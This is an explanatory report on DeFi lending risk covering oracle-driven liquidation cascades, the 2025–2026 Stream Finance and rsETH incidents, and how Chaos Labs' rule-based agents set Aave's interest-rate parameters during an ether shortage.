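Suppose each 1% fall in the oracle's price exposes another $200,000 of collateral to liquidation. If the oracle is tied to the pool, the first $500,000 sale lowers its price by 9.3% and exposes $1.86 million more, nearly four times the first round. If the oracle's price falls only a tenth as far, the sale exposes $186,000. Liquidating that exposes about $69,000 more, and the chain dies out at roughly $800,000 in total. Each round is larger than the last if a dollar of liquidation exposes more than one further dollar, and smaller if it exposes less.

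The broader oracle can expose lenders to losses by delaying further liquidations. After the first sale, it still values the collateral at close to the old price, while the pool pays 9.3% less, a gap larger than the 5% bonus. Another liquidator who depends on that pool can't make a profit until arbitrage bots have brought the price back. Unsafe loans may therefore go unliquidated for a while, which is harmless only if the market recovers.

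Even an accurate oracle doesn't help when the liquidated position makes up most of the market. A few days before the AAVE case, BAL, the token of the exchange Balancer, fell 60% in two hours. Chaos Labs attributes the fall to the liquidation of one holder, who had posted most of the BAL used as collateral across lending markets. With no deeper market elsewhere to pull the price back, an accurate oracle just reports the fall. Aave ended up with about $30,000 of bad debt. The loss was probably small because Aave had been winding down its BAL lending for two months.

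### The same arithmetic for a treasury

A treasury agent that rebalances receives no liquidation bonus to offset its price impact. Suppose an organisation has $10 million, of which $4 million is in its own token, and its agent must cut that share from 40% to 30%. The agent sells $1 million of the token into the $10 million reserve. It receives $909,000, so the trade costs $91,000, and the token's price in the pool falls by 17.4%.

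The agent's next move depends on which price it uses. At the pool's new price, the remaining tokens are worth $2.48 million, or 26% of the treasury, so an agent with a simple rule would calculate that it had sold too much and buy some back. If the price on other exchanges hasn't moved, an agent using that price would calculate a share of almost exactly 30% and stop.

Splitting the order reduces its cost only if the pool's price recovers between sales. Ten sales of $100,000 in a row raise the same $909,000 if nobody else trades in between. If arbitrage bots restore the price after each sale, the total cost drops to about $10,000. But splitting the order takes longer, so the market may move before the last sale, and a regular schedule lets other traders sell first. As a rough guide, selling 1% of the reserve costs 1% of the sale's value and lowers the pool's price by 2%.

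A person made the most extreme trade of this type on record. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that on 12 March 2026 a user of Aave's website exchanged $50.4 million of USDT for about $36,000 of AAVE. A solver, a bot that finds routes for trades, chose the route, which Whale Alert's *Trader swaps $50M on Aave but receives just 324 AAVE* (2026) traces. The first step turned the USDT into 17,958 ether and lost about $13.6 million. The second put all of that ether, worth about $37 million, into a small pool that paid out 331 AAVE.

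ForkLog gives that pool's liquidity as $73,000. If half of this was AAVE, the formula predicts an average price of 0.1% of the starting price and a payout of about $36,000, which is what the user got. When a sale is a thousand times larger than the reserve, the seller receives almost all of the other token in the pool.

The website had warned of a 99.9% price impact, but the user ticked a box and confirmed the trade on a phone. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that Aave treated the loss as the predictable result of trading in an illiquid market. CoW Swap, the service that supplied the solver, also blamed its own infrastructure, including failed solvers and an outdated limit on network fees. Both explanations can be true, since a better route would have saved much of the money and the user could have declined the bad one.

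Aave now blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user switches the protection off. That limit is loose for routine treasury work. If the 25% refers to the average loss, an agent could still sell one-third of the reserve, which in the $10 million example loses over $800,000. The block also appears to be a feature of Aave's own interface, so an agent that calls the exchange contracts directly would get neither the block nor the warning. Its operator has to build the check into the agent or into the contract that holds the money.

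### The crash of 10 October 2025

The analysis so far has held other prices constant, but in the crash of 10 October 2025 prices fell across the market. After President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, bitcoin fell by about 12% in half an hour and ether by about 20%, according to Chaos Labs (2025). Many smaller tokens lost more than half their value within ten minutes.

The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of positions forcibly closed across the crypto market in a day, which is probably an undercount because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations. Lending was a small part of this, with Aave's liquidations making up around 1% of the total. Chaos Labs put them at about $180 million, while Aave Labs' *How Aave Liquidations Perform Under Volatile Conditions* reports more than $250 million. The two may have counted different hours or networks.

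Over half of CoinGlass's total came from Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, so the on-chain share was well above 1%. The figures also measure different things, since derivatives totals are based on the full size of a leveraged position and Aave's on the collateral that liquidators took.

On a derivatives exchange, unlike a lending protocol, each trader's gain is another trader's loss. If a losing trader's deposit runs out and the exchange's reserve fund can't cover the rest, the exchange can't pay the winners in full. It then closes winning positions as well, which the industry calls auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid and several other exchanges did this on 10 October.

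Suppose an agent owns ether and has bet against ether with a derivative, so that a fall in price costs it nothing overall. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, the agent keeps the profit so far but now owns unprotected ether in a falling market. The agent's own records will contain no trade, so an operator who monitors only what the agent does would miss the change. The operator also needs an alarm on what the agent holds.

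It was also hard to tell what assets were worth that day. USDe, another dollar token, fell below $0.70 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Blockworks' *Risk management is paramount* explains that Aave's borrowers were unaffected because Aave had fixed its price for USDe to that of USDT. If Aave had used Binance's price, any loan backed only by USDe with a health factor below 1.43 would have been open to liquidation. The fixed price was controversial because, if USDe's reserves had been damaged, Aave would have kept lending against USDe at more than it was worth. It worked because the low price turned out to be a problem with one exchange.

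Aave's price for LINK, the token of the oracle provider Chainlink, fell with the market. In the discussion below Chaos Labs' report, a borrower complained of a liquidation at about $9.92 when price-tracking sites showed a low of just over $10. Another user replied that LINK had traded at $7.90 on Binance. Both may be right, since these are lows on different venues in the same few minutes, and an oracle has to report a single price.

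Aave's oracle was also late for some tokens, because Chainlink's sealed auction for the right to act on a price update delayed some updates by five blocks, or one minute. By then, on-chain prices differed from the new oracle price by 32% for LINK and 45% for AAVE. A step that large takes a loan from safe to bad debt without giving liquidators a chance to act. At a liquidation threshold of 75%, a loan with a health factor of 1 has collateral worth 133% of its debt, and a sudden 32% fall reduces that to 91%.

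Aave had about $500,000 of bad debt and expected losses, against roughly $2 million in revenue from the liquidations. Most of the shortfall came from someone who used ether as collateral to borrow two thinly traded tokens, CRV and ENS, while their oracle prices were out of date. Chaos Labs says the delay did little further harm because prices rebounded, and that a longer fall could have produced more bad debt. The good result was therefore partly luck. A person could not have helped during the one-minute delay, so any useful safeguard, such as lower borrowing limits or a faster oracle, had to be in place beforehand.

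### Do liquidations drag down the wider market?

Chiu and Danisman found no lasting effect on prices. Their data cover Aave's current version on Ethereum from its launch in January 2023 to May 2025, before the October crash. Their price test uses only the ten largest waves of liquidations in that period, which made up about 80% of the money liquidated. The biggest, in August 2024, came to $258 million across 2,169 liquidations, and three borrowers accounted for 19% of it. In some smaller waves, three borrowers accounted for more than 70%.

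For each wave, the researchers measured how far each liquidated token's price had moved from the day before to as much as twenty days after. They subtracted the movement of a benchmark, either Litecoin, which DeFi lenders don't take as collateral, or an index of the thirty largest crypto assets. They found no statistically significant evidence that tokens with more liquidation relative to their total market value fell further. Prices fell for four to six days after a wave, but so did the benchmarks.

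This is decent evidence that liquidations of the size Aave had then don't have a large, lasting effect on the price of one major token relative to others. It is much weaker evidence on whether the effects spread across the market. If forced sales of ether pull down the entire market, they pull down Litecoin and the index too, so subtracting the benchmark removes that effect. The index also includes ether and bitcoin, the assets being liquidated. And the paper's model allows for a separate average movement in each wave, which absorbs any effect shared by all the tokens.

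The amounts are also tiny compared with the measure the paper uses. All ether was worth about $300 billion in August 2024, so the largest wave would have been less than 0.1% of that even if every dollar had been ether. Four tokens, all versions of ether or bitcoin, made up about 90% of the liquidated money, so the sample provides little evidence about AAVE or BAL, where one borrower can hold more than the exchanges can absorb. Daily prices also can't show a cascade that begins and ends within an hour. Chiu and Danisman acknowledge that their model may miss indirect effects.

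Studies that look more closely at the exchanges do find an effect. Lehar and Parlour tracked sales by flash-loan liquidators on nine decentralised exchanges and found that part of the price drop was temporary and part permanent, much as with large share sales on a stock market. *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi* (2025), another Bank of Canada paper, finds smaller price drops after auctions than after liquidations at a fixed bonus, because competition raises the price paid for the collateral and less of it has to be sold. Its theoretical model predicts the reverse when taking part is expensive, a situation that resembles MakerDAO's in March 2020. These findings are compatible with Chiu and Danisman's, because a sale can move an exchange's price for minutes or hours without visibly affecting the token's price relative to the market a week later.

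All of these studies probably understate the selling, because they count only liquidations. Sales that borrowers make to avoid liquidation affect the market in the same way. In early February 2026, according to CryptoSlate, the investment firm Trend Research cut its holdings from about 601,000 ether to 488,000, selling to repay its loans before anyone could liquidate them. Protective bots do the same on a smaller scale.

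The more recent data are worrying but don't settle whether forced sales cause further liquidations. *Collateral Liquidation* (2026), an unsigned article using figures from the analytics firm Datum Labs, puts liquidations on Aave's Ethereum markets at 0.65% of outstanding loans in the October 2025 crash, 1.35% in February 2026 and 2.23% in June. The share rose mostly because outstanding loans fell from $22.3 billion in October to $7.5 billion in June, while the amount liquidated rose only from $145 million to $168 million. The article says each forced sale in June helped cause the next, but its only evidence is weekly totals, which would look the same if ether had fallen for some other reason and triggered the liquidations.

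## Stream Finance, November 2025, and rsETH, April 2026: exposure concentrated in a few counterparties

In early November 2025, Stream Finance, which sold a dollar-based yield token called xUSD, announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of Stream's money. Vaults run by several other firms had lent against xUSD, so people who had never dealt with Stream also faced losses. In April 2026, an attacker stole a token called rsETH and used it as collateral to borrow about $193 million of ether from Aave, and ordinary ether depositors then couldn't withdraw. Both groups of depositors depended on an issuer they hadn't chosen. In both cases, the contracts and bots followed fixed rules, and people made most of the important decisions.

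### One debtor behind several vaults

Stream took dollar tokens from depositors and gave them xUSD, which worked like a share in a fund. The target price of xUSD was about $1.27 by November 2025, according to Protos' *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss, xUSD depegs 75%*. Another firm, Elixir, issued deUSD and aimed to keep it at one dollar.

Stream and Elixir lent to and bought from each other. The Defiant's *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* recounts an analysis by Schlag, who leads the yield platform Yearn. Stream received millions in USDC, a dollar token, passed it through several addresses, swapped it for USDT and used the USDT to mint deUSD. Elixir meanwhile supplied USDC to a private Morpho vault where Stream was the only borrower and xUSD was the collateral. Rekt's *The Loop Contagion* reports that Elixir, the vault's only depositor, supplied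 $70 million and Stream borrowed $65 million.

The collateral gave Elixir little protection, because xUSD would lose its value just when Stream couldn't repay. Elixir also couldn't easily withdraw its money, because the market held about $5 million in cash and the rest had to come from Stream.

Other curators had approved Stream's tokens as collateral in markets on Euler, Silo, Morpho and Gearbox. The research group Yields and More counted nearly $285 million of direct loans. CoinMarketCap's *Stream Finance Stablecoin xUSD Crashes 77% After $93M Loss* lists TelosC, Elixir, MEV Capital and Varlamore among the most exposed curators. TelosC accounted for about $123 million, according to Live Bitcoin News' *DeFi Investigators Uncover $284M Risk Exposure in Stream Finance*, and Elixir for $68 million. Someone who split their savings between a TelosC vault, an MEV Capital vault and deUSD could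 therefore have held three products that relied on Stream to repay.

### How $1 becomes $8.13 of deposits

Lending in a circle also made these businesses look larger than they were. In a simplified version, every token is worth $1 and the market lends up to 90% of the collateral's value. A depositor gives Stream $1 of outside money and receives $1 of xUSD. Stream spends the cash on deUSD, and Elixir supplies that cash to a lending market. The depositor posts the xUSD there as collateral, borrows 90 cents and deposits it with Stream to start the next round.

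| Round | xUSD issued | deUSD issued | Supplied to the market | Borrowed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.81 |
| 3 | $0.81 | $0.81 | $0.81 | – |
| Total | $2.71 | $2.71 | $2.71 | $1.71 |

A website that adds up deposits at Stream, Elixir and the lending market would report $8.13. The market still holds only $1 in cash, the $2.71 supplied minus the $1.71 borrowed. After n rounds, the deposits at each of the three total (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 dollars, which approaches $10 as n grows.

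If nobody else joins, the claims cancel out and one depositor is owed one dollar. The harm comes when other lenders see a large, growing token and accept it as collateral. Suppose a second person puts $1 into a different vault that lends against xUSD, and the loop borrows 90 cents of it. That person depends on Stream for 90% of their money, even if the vault's name and curator have no connection with Stream.

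The real multiple is uncertain. Dune, a blockchain data company, repeats an allegation that $1.9 million minted $14.5 million of xUSD, 7.6 times as much. Reaching that multiple at 90% a round would take about fourteen rounds. Rekt reports three complete rounds on 27 October, which could at most have tripled the money, so either the loop also ran on other days or Stream issued more xUSD than it received in cash. For the firm as a whole, COIN360 gives about $160 million of user deposits and $520 million of assets deployed, a multiple of 3.25.

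If lenders supplied the other $360 million, the $93 million loss was 18% of Stream's assets but 58% of its own depositors' money, which helps explain why it did so much damage.

### After the $93 million loss

The first widely noticed warning came on 28 October, when a trader known as CBB told people to withdraw from vaults on Morpho and Euler that were exposed to xUSD. Some lending platforms tried for days to reach Stream and got no answer, according to Yellow's *XUSD Stablecoin Crashes 70% to $0.30 After Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million*. Deposits at Stream fell from over $200 million to $98 million in just over a week, including a $50 million drop in a single day.

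Stream then disclosed the loss and stopped withdrawals. In a statement quoted in The Defiant's *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss*, it blamed an external fund manager. Within about a day, xUSD was trading at around $0.26. A depositor or vault operator who acted on the first warning had roughly six days to leave, but only if they knew that a vault held xUSD and if the underlying market still had cash.

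Elixir's loan to Stream made up 65% of deUSD's backing, and Elixir discontinued the token within days. By 7 November it had redeemed deUSD for 80% of holders, and the token's price was about $0.015, according to Crypto News Navigator's *DeFi Platform Elixir Halts Support for deUSD After Stream Finance's $93M Loss* (2025). The 80% is a share of holders, not of the deUSD they held. If the $68 million loan was 65% of the backing, the rest was about $37 million, so without outside help Elixir could have fully repaid only holders whose combined deUSD was worth no more than that.

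Deposits in yield vaults across DeFi fell by almost half over the following month, from about $10 billion, and then recovered to around $6 billion, according to Protos' *Four months on, MEV Capital falls victim to $4B DeFi daisy chain*. MEV Capital had used leveraged strategies involving deUSD. The assets it managed fell from $1.5 billion to $300 million, and one of its partners took it over.

Most of MEV Capital's decline must have come from withdrawals and falling prices. Lenders other than TelosC and Elixir had lent Stream about $94 million directly. Even if MEV Capital had held all of those loans and all of deUSD's backing, the total would be about $200 million, a sixth of the decline in its assets. An operator therefore has to plan for client withdrawals as well as for bad loans.

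Contracts automatically minted tokens, accepted collateral and paid out loans. People approved xUSD as collateral, hired the fund manager, stopped withdrawals and discontinued deUSD. It is unclear whether a person or a script ran the loop, or how much of the lending came from automated allocators.

### The theft of rsETH

Ethereum pays people to stake ether, which means locking it up to help run the network. The protocol Kelp stakes its depositors' ether, pledges the same ether as security for other services, and issues rsETH as a tradable receipt. Copies of rsETH circulate on cheaper networks. For each copy, an Ethereum contract called the adapter is supposed to hold one real rsETH, which it releases when someone destroys the copy. LayerZero, which provides messaging between networks, supplied the bridge.

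On one route, Kelp required only one verifier to confirm that the copies had been destroyed. The attacker corrupted the data this verifier relied on. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, the adapter accepted a forged message and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) ranks this as the largest of 135 incidents in the first half of 2026, accounting for 31% of the money lost.

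Selling that much rsETH on exchanges would have pushed its price down sharply. Aave instead lent against it at the oracle's price, whatever the size of the loan. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* shows that the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH on Ethereum and Arbitrum and borrowed 82,650 ether, plus a small amount of staked ether. The largest loan was $121 million against $131 million of collateral, or nearly 93% of the collateral's value. Aave's contracts accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine rsETH.

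| Time after the theft | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Aave's Guardian, a group with emergency powers, starts freezing rsETH |
| 21 hours | Aave cuts ether borrowing rates on four smaller networks |
| 32 hours | The Guardian freezes ether on six markets, so nobody can open new loans against it |
| 35 hours | Aave cuts ether rates on its main Ethereum market |
| 3 days | Arbitrum's Security Council freezes 30,766 ether |
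| 18 days | Aave liquidates the attacker's loans |

Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), the notice it posted that day, gives the time of the first freeze. The attacker had taken out all the loans by then.

The theft was visible on-chain almost at once. The adapter's balance dropped from 116,723 rsETH to 223 in one block, while the number of copies on other networks stayed the same. A program comparing the two numbers could have raised an alarm within seconds. But people still had to decide on the freeze, and the attacker needed only minutes to spread the tokens across seven addresses.

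Kelp blocked a second forged message, for 40,000 rsETH, by freezing the receiving address. TokenLogic, an adviser to Aave, counts the 40,373 rsETH that Kelp later held in the adapter as recovered. Most of this was probably stolen rsETH that went back into the adapter when the attacker moved 36,167 rsETH to Arbitrum and used them as collateral. That transfer would have locked the same number in the adapter and created new copies on Arbitrum.

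Aave's earlier decisions had made the theft more costly. According to one commenter on Aave's forum, its limit on rsETH deposits was 530,000, which would have allowed Aave to hold 84% of all the rsETH in existence. *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (2026) had modelled losses on a similar token, ezETH, on the network Linea, where the maximum loan was 72.5% of the collateral. At that limit, the collateral can lose 27.5% of its value before lenders lose money, compared with about 7% for the attacker's largest loan.

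### Ether pools with nothing left to withdraw

The attacker's loans on Ethereum equalled only about 2% of the ether deposited there two days later, while those on Arbitrum equalled 21%. Other depositors then rushed to withdraw, and $8.45 billion flowed out of Aave, according to Bitcoinist's *Kelp DAO Hacker Just Moved $175 Million In Ethereum And Started Laundering*. By 20 April, ether pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle were at 100% utilisation, with less than $20 of ether left in each.

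A commenter on Aave's forum pointed out that bots can watch for the next repayment and withdraw it before ordinary depositors can. An automated treasury agent might recover its owner's funds this way, but only by taking cash that another depositor was waiting for.

Liquidation also becomes harder when all the ether in a pool has been borrowed. Aave then can't pay a liquidator in ether and can only hand over aWETH, a claim on ether in the pool. Liquidators using flash loans would need an immediate buyer for that claim. That leaves firms with their own cash that are willing to wait for ether to return to the pool. In Kamat's data, a small group already handles much of Aave's liquidations.

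This weakness would have become serious if ether had fallen sharply. Aave estimated that a 20% fall would make $53 million of other loans on Ethereum eligible for liquidation, and a 50% fall $940 million. It put the resulting bad debt at $169,000 and $101 million respectively, but those estimates assume that liquidators carry out the liquidations.

One user asked Aave to raise the borrowing rate for fully borrowed pools above the level its formula set. Aave instead lowered it to 3% on the four smaller networks, saying this would keep borrowing rates sustainable. Many borrowers there were running leveraged loops with health factors around 1.03, so high interest would have pushed them closer to liquidation at a bad time. But lower rates also give borrowers less reason to repay, so depositors wait longer to withdraw.

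### Who paid in the end

The attacker's loans couldn't be liquidated at first because the oracle still used the price from before the theft. The size of any loss for Aave also depended on how Kelp shared out the missing backing, so Aave modelled two outcomes:

| | Every rsETH loses value | Only copies on other networks lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in rsETH's value | 15.1% | 73.5% |
| Aave's bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
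| Share of ether deposits lost on Ethereum | 1.5% | 0% |
| Share of ether deposits lost on Mantle | 9.5% | 71.5% |

Aave loses more if the loss is confined to some of the rsETH than if it is spread across all of it, because the extra collateral on unaffected loans can't cover shortfalls on the others. With $93 borrowed against $100 of rsETH, the 15.1% fall from spreading the loss costs lenders about $8, while the 73.5% fall from confining it costs them about $67.

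Neither outcome happened, because other organisations filled the gap. *rsETH Incident Funding Update* (TokenLogic, 2026) put the gap at 120,015 ether after counting the rsETH that Kelp had frozen. Arbitrum's frozen ether and the expected proceeds from liquidating the attacker's loans would reduce it to 75,081 ether. Several protocols and individuals pledged 14,570 ether, Mantle offered a credit line of up to 30,000 ether, and TokenLogic proposed that Aave's treasury give 25,000 ether, worth about $58 million at the time.

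Aave liquidated the attacker's positions on 6 May, after a vote to change the rsETH oracle price, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). *Aave Plans Sweeping Risk Overhaul After Kelp Hack* (2026) reports that by the end of May, rsETH was fully backed again and Aave had restored its normal ether lending terms. Depositors therefore seem to have avoided a direct loss of principal, though some couldn't access their money for part of that time.

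The final cost to the rescuers was not yet known. The attacker moved 75,701 ether within hours of Arbitrum's freeze, so the freeze covered less than 30% of the ether the attacker held at the time. Creditors with court judgments connected to North Korea also claimed the frozen ether, because investigators linked the theft to the North Korean group Lazarus. A judge allowed the frozen ether to be transferred to Aave's company but kept the legal restraint on it, according to CryptoNinjas' *Aave Unveils $71M rsETH Recovery Push as DAO Votes and Court Orders* (2026).

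Aave also had an insurance fund, Umbrella, in which users stake deposits to cover bad debt in return for extra yield. It held about $54 million of ether, but by 20 April the owners of 80% of that had started the 20-day withdrawal process. Aave's advisers recommended pausing the fund to stop them from withdrawing. Several users objected that the fund's terms promised automatic payouts and a fixed exit period. An operator who relies on a reserve like this should check how much of it stakers can withdraw before a loss becomes official.

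### Counting exposure by final debtor

An operator can find hidden concentration by following each holding down to whoever must finally repay. The exposure to a debtor is the sum, over all holdings, of the amount held times the share of its backing that depends on that debtor. Take a made-up treasury with $10 million:

| Holding | Amount | Curator | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault A | $4 million | X | Loans against ether |
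| Vault B | $3 million | X | Loans to Stream against xUSD |
| Vault C | $2 million | Y | Loans against deUSD |
| deUSD | $1 million | – | Elixir's reserves |

When exposures are grouped by name, the largest is Vault A, at 40%. But if 65% of deUSD's backing is a loan to Stream, the treasury's exposure to Stream is 3 + 0.65 × (2 + 1), or $4.95 million, almost half of the total. This figure slightly overstates the exposure through Vault C, because its borrowers post more deUSD than they owe. When exposures are grouped by curator, X controls 70%. These percentages overlap, so the operator needs a separate limit for each grouping.

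Only part of this information is on the blockchain:

| Sort by | Readable on-chain | Not readable on-chain |
|---|---|---|
| Final debtor | Each borrower's address, debt and collateral | Who owns an address; money lent to outside managers |
| Issuer | Tokens issued and any reserves held in contracts | Reserves at exchanges, funds or companies |
| Oracle | Its address, the price it gives and when that last changed | How reliable its outside data are |
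| Curator | The address that sets a vault's limits, and the limits | Who controls the address; private agreements |

Schlag could trace Stream's loop and private loan through public records before the collapse, but the records didn't show what the fund manager was doing. In the rsETH case, the adapter's balance was public, but the corruption of the verifier's data happened elsewhere. The oracle was also a shared weakness because the rsETH price relied on Kelp's own exchange rate. An operator who treated Kelp and the oracle as independent safeguards was therefore counting one safeguard twice.

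Some chains of exposure end outside crypto. Midas, a firm that puts funds on the blockchain as tokens, offers mF-ONE, which is linked to a private credit fund. When the token fell by 2%, Chaos Labs traced the loss to a bankrupt car-parts supplier. Steakhouse, a curator whose vault lent against the token, called Chaos Labs' account inaccurate and selective. Depositors couldn't tell from blockchain data who was right and had to rely on reports from Midas, which had disclosed an error in its reporting on mF-ONE.

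### Did separate markets contain the damage?

Defenders of curated vaults argue that separate markets limit contagion. In Aave's main pools, depositors share the risk of every asset Aave accepts as collateral, while a lender in a Morpho vault is exposed only to the markets that vault uses. After the rsETH theft, users on Aave's forum pointed out that Morpho was almost unaffected. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) says this separation is in theory one of the most valuable features of vaults, but that users can't clearly see each vault's risks.

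The rsETH case partly supports the argument. An ether depositor on Mantle who had never used rsETH could have lost 71% of their deposit, which couldn't have happened in a market that didn't accept rsETH. But the attacker needed somewhere to borrow nearly $200 million, and Aave had by far the deepest ether pools. Morpho may have escaped partly because its rsETH markets were too small to be worth using, so comparing it with Aave doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

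Stream is a harder case for the defenders, because the loans were already in separate markets on Morpho, Euler and Silo. Separation protected vaults that held neither xUSD nor anything that depended on it, but not vaults whose curators had chosen the same issuer. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had warned that failing collateral would affect every protocol connected to it. Elixir's private market was as separate as a market can be, yet the loan there caused deUSD to collapse. Vaults with the same design lost money again after the protocol Resolv was exploited in March 2026.

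Separate markets also concentrate losses. In Aave's large Ethereum pool, $92 million of bad debt would have cost each ether depositor 1.5%, while a small market with the same loans could have lost most of its deposits. Separate markets suit depositors who can check what a vault holds but are dangerous for those who choose one by name or yield.

Aave is moving towards more separation. According to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026), its risk adviser LlamaRisk proposed in November 2026 to freeze $1.33 billion of collateral in the main pool, including rsETH and two forms of bitcoin, and shift such assets towards a newer version of Aave. Borrowers owed $1.03 billion in the affected markets, so many would need time to repay or move their loans.

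## Aave's automated risk agents, February and March 2026: one slow failure and one fast one

In February 2026, while Aave's ether pool was running out of available ether, the agent that set part of the pool's borrowing rate lowered that rate. In March, another agent made its first change to a price cap, and within two minutes liquidators repaid $26.6 million of debt on loans that had been safe one block earlier. Chaos Labs wrote and operated both agents, which followed fixed rules and used powers that Aave's token holders had granted.

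### How a calculation at Chaos Labs became a setting on Aave

Aave has too many settings to hold a vote on each change. Chaos Labs said it helped run over 250 markets on 19 blockchains and sent hundreds of changes a month. Aave had therefore created Risk Stewards, contracts that allow small changes without a vote. People made some of these changes and software made the rest.

The automated route got a new design in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, a draft proposal that token holders backed in November 2025. BGD Labs did Aave's protocol engineering at the time. Under this design, an update takes four steps:

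1. A program at Chaos Labs, running outside the blockchain, computes a new value and publishes it to a contract. Chaos Labs calls this contract a risk oracle, though it supplies recommended settings and not prices.
2. An automation network, usually Chainlink's, notices the new value and calls a contract named the Agent Hub.
3. The Hub and its modules check that enough time has passed since the last change and that the new value is within the permitted range.
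4. A small contract, one for each type of setting, writes the value into Aave.

*AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists most of the limits that apply in the third step, and Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* on the March incident gives the one for price caps:

| Setting | Largest single change | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on deposits and borrowing | 30% of the current value | 3 days |
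| Steep part of the interest rate, main Ethereum market | 4 percentage points | 8 hours |
| Exchange rate that anchors a price cap | 3% increase | 3 days |

These limits control how far and how often a setting moves, but not whether the move makes sense, so an agent could cut a rate by four points when it should have raised it by four.

No person approves an update before it takes effect. If an update is wrong, token holders can vote to remove the agent, which is slow, or the manual Risk Stewards can change the setting. In early 2026 a manual change needed signatures from both Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, so the firm that ran the agents had to agree to any manual correction of their updates.

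The auditors Zellic and Hexens had reviewed the agents' contracts. Outsiders had no access to the program that computed the values.

### A lower rate for an emptying pool

The agent in the February case set Slope2, the number of percentage points that the borrowing rate gains between the target utilisation and 100%. For ether on Aave's main Ethereum market, the target was 92% and the rate there was 2.35%, so above the target:

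rate = 2.35% + Slope2 × (utilisation − 92%) ÷ 8%

Slope2 for ether had long been fixed at 20%, which gave a top rate of 22.35%. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* argued that such a steep fixed slope makes a shortage worse. Many ether borrowers run leveraged loops with staked ether and earn margins of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year. When a large depositor leaves, the rate jumps at once and these borrowers rush to unwind, while new deposits take longer to arrive.

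Chaos Labs proposed a slope that starts low and grows for as long as the shortage lasts:

- overshoot = (utilisation − target) ÷ (100% − target)
- new Slope2 = old Slope2 × exp(k × overshoot × time passed)

Here exp is the exponential function and k sets the speed. At 96% utilisation the overshoot is 0.5. If k made Slope2 double every day at that level, a Slope2 of 8% would become 16% after one day and 32% after two. Once utilisation falls below the target, Slope2 shrinks exponentially towards a floor. According to the proposal, the upper and lower bounds "are enforced mechanically, not heuristically."

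The agent took over with Slope2 at 8%. Its first real test came in February, and LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) reconstructed it hour by hour from blockchain data:

| Time (UTC) | Utilisation | Slope2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | 92.5%, above target for the first time | 8% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | 95.42% | Cut to 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | Above target | Raised to 8.36% |
| 7 February, 11:00 | Above target | Raised to 9.75% |
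| 7 February, 15:00 | 93.8%; Risk Stewards raise the target to 94% | 9.75% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Below target | Down to 6.73% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | Above 94% again | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | 99.85% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | Above target | Raised to 9.15% |

So the agent's first action in a shortage was to make borrowing cheaper, and it took twenty hours to raise Slope2 above its starting value. During the second and worse shortage, it did nothing for 43 hours. Late on 14 February, one address withdrew 69,378 ether, worth about $139 million, and within hours the pool had almost no ether left to withdraw. Chaos Labs' figures suggest that deposits totalled roughly 2.5 million ether by then, which at 99.85% utilisation leaves under 4,000 available.

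LlamaRisk also reports that Slope2 spent 125 consecutive hours below its published floor of 8%. The dates it gives, from 05:00 on 12 February to 10:00 on 16 February, span only 101 hours. Adding the 14 hours on 6 and 7 February brings the total to only 115. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument much, since both 101 and 125 hours are more than four days.

### Was the cut a mistake?

Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that the cut was deliberate. Returns on staked ether had fallen, so borrowers with leveraged loops were already earning less, and higher rates might have pushed them into a disorderly exit. Before the second shortage, the queue to stake new ether had passed 60 days and some related tokens showed signs of losing their usual price, so the agent's policy slowed the growth of Slope2. Chaos Labs attributed the long gaps between updates to the eight-hour limit and a rule that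 skips very small changes. It described the 8% as a starting value that it was free to adjust.

The last point is hard to reconcile with Chaos Labs' documents. In its proposal, Chaos Labs promised a "credible" floor. According to the post that set the values for each market, which LlamaRisk quotes, Slope2 would start at its minimum. Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* listed 8% for ether and said that Slope2 returns to its baseline after a shortage. LlamaRisk's reading was the natural one, but the contracts limited only the size and frequency of changes, so nothing on the blockchain enforced a floor.

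The update limits don't explain the low values either. With four points allowed every eight hours, the agent could have gone from 8% to 20% in three updates over sixteen hours. The largest change in the table is 3.02 points, and the largest increase is 2.42. It is also unclear from the reply whether a person stepped in or the program acted unaided, because it calls the first cut a "deliberate decision" but attributes the later delay to a policy "as derived by our algorithm".

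The cut may have done little harm. At 95.42% utilisation, the formula gives a borrowing rate of 5.77% with Slope2 at 8% and 5.13% after the cut. In its comments on the original proposal, LlamaRisk reported on repayments from June to August 2025. It found that ether borrowers repaid about 4,000 extra ether an hour when the rate passed 4%, with no statistically significant further effect at 6.5%. If that pattern still held in February, the cut probably had little effect on repayments, because both rates are above 4%.

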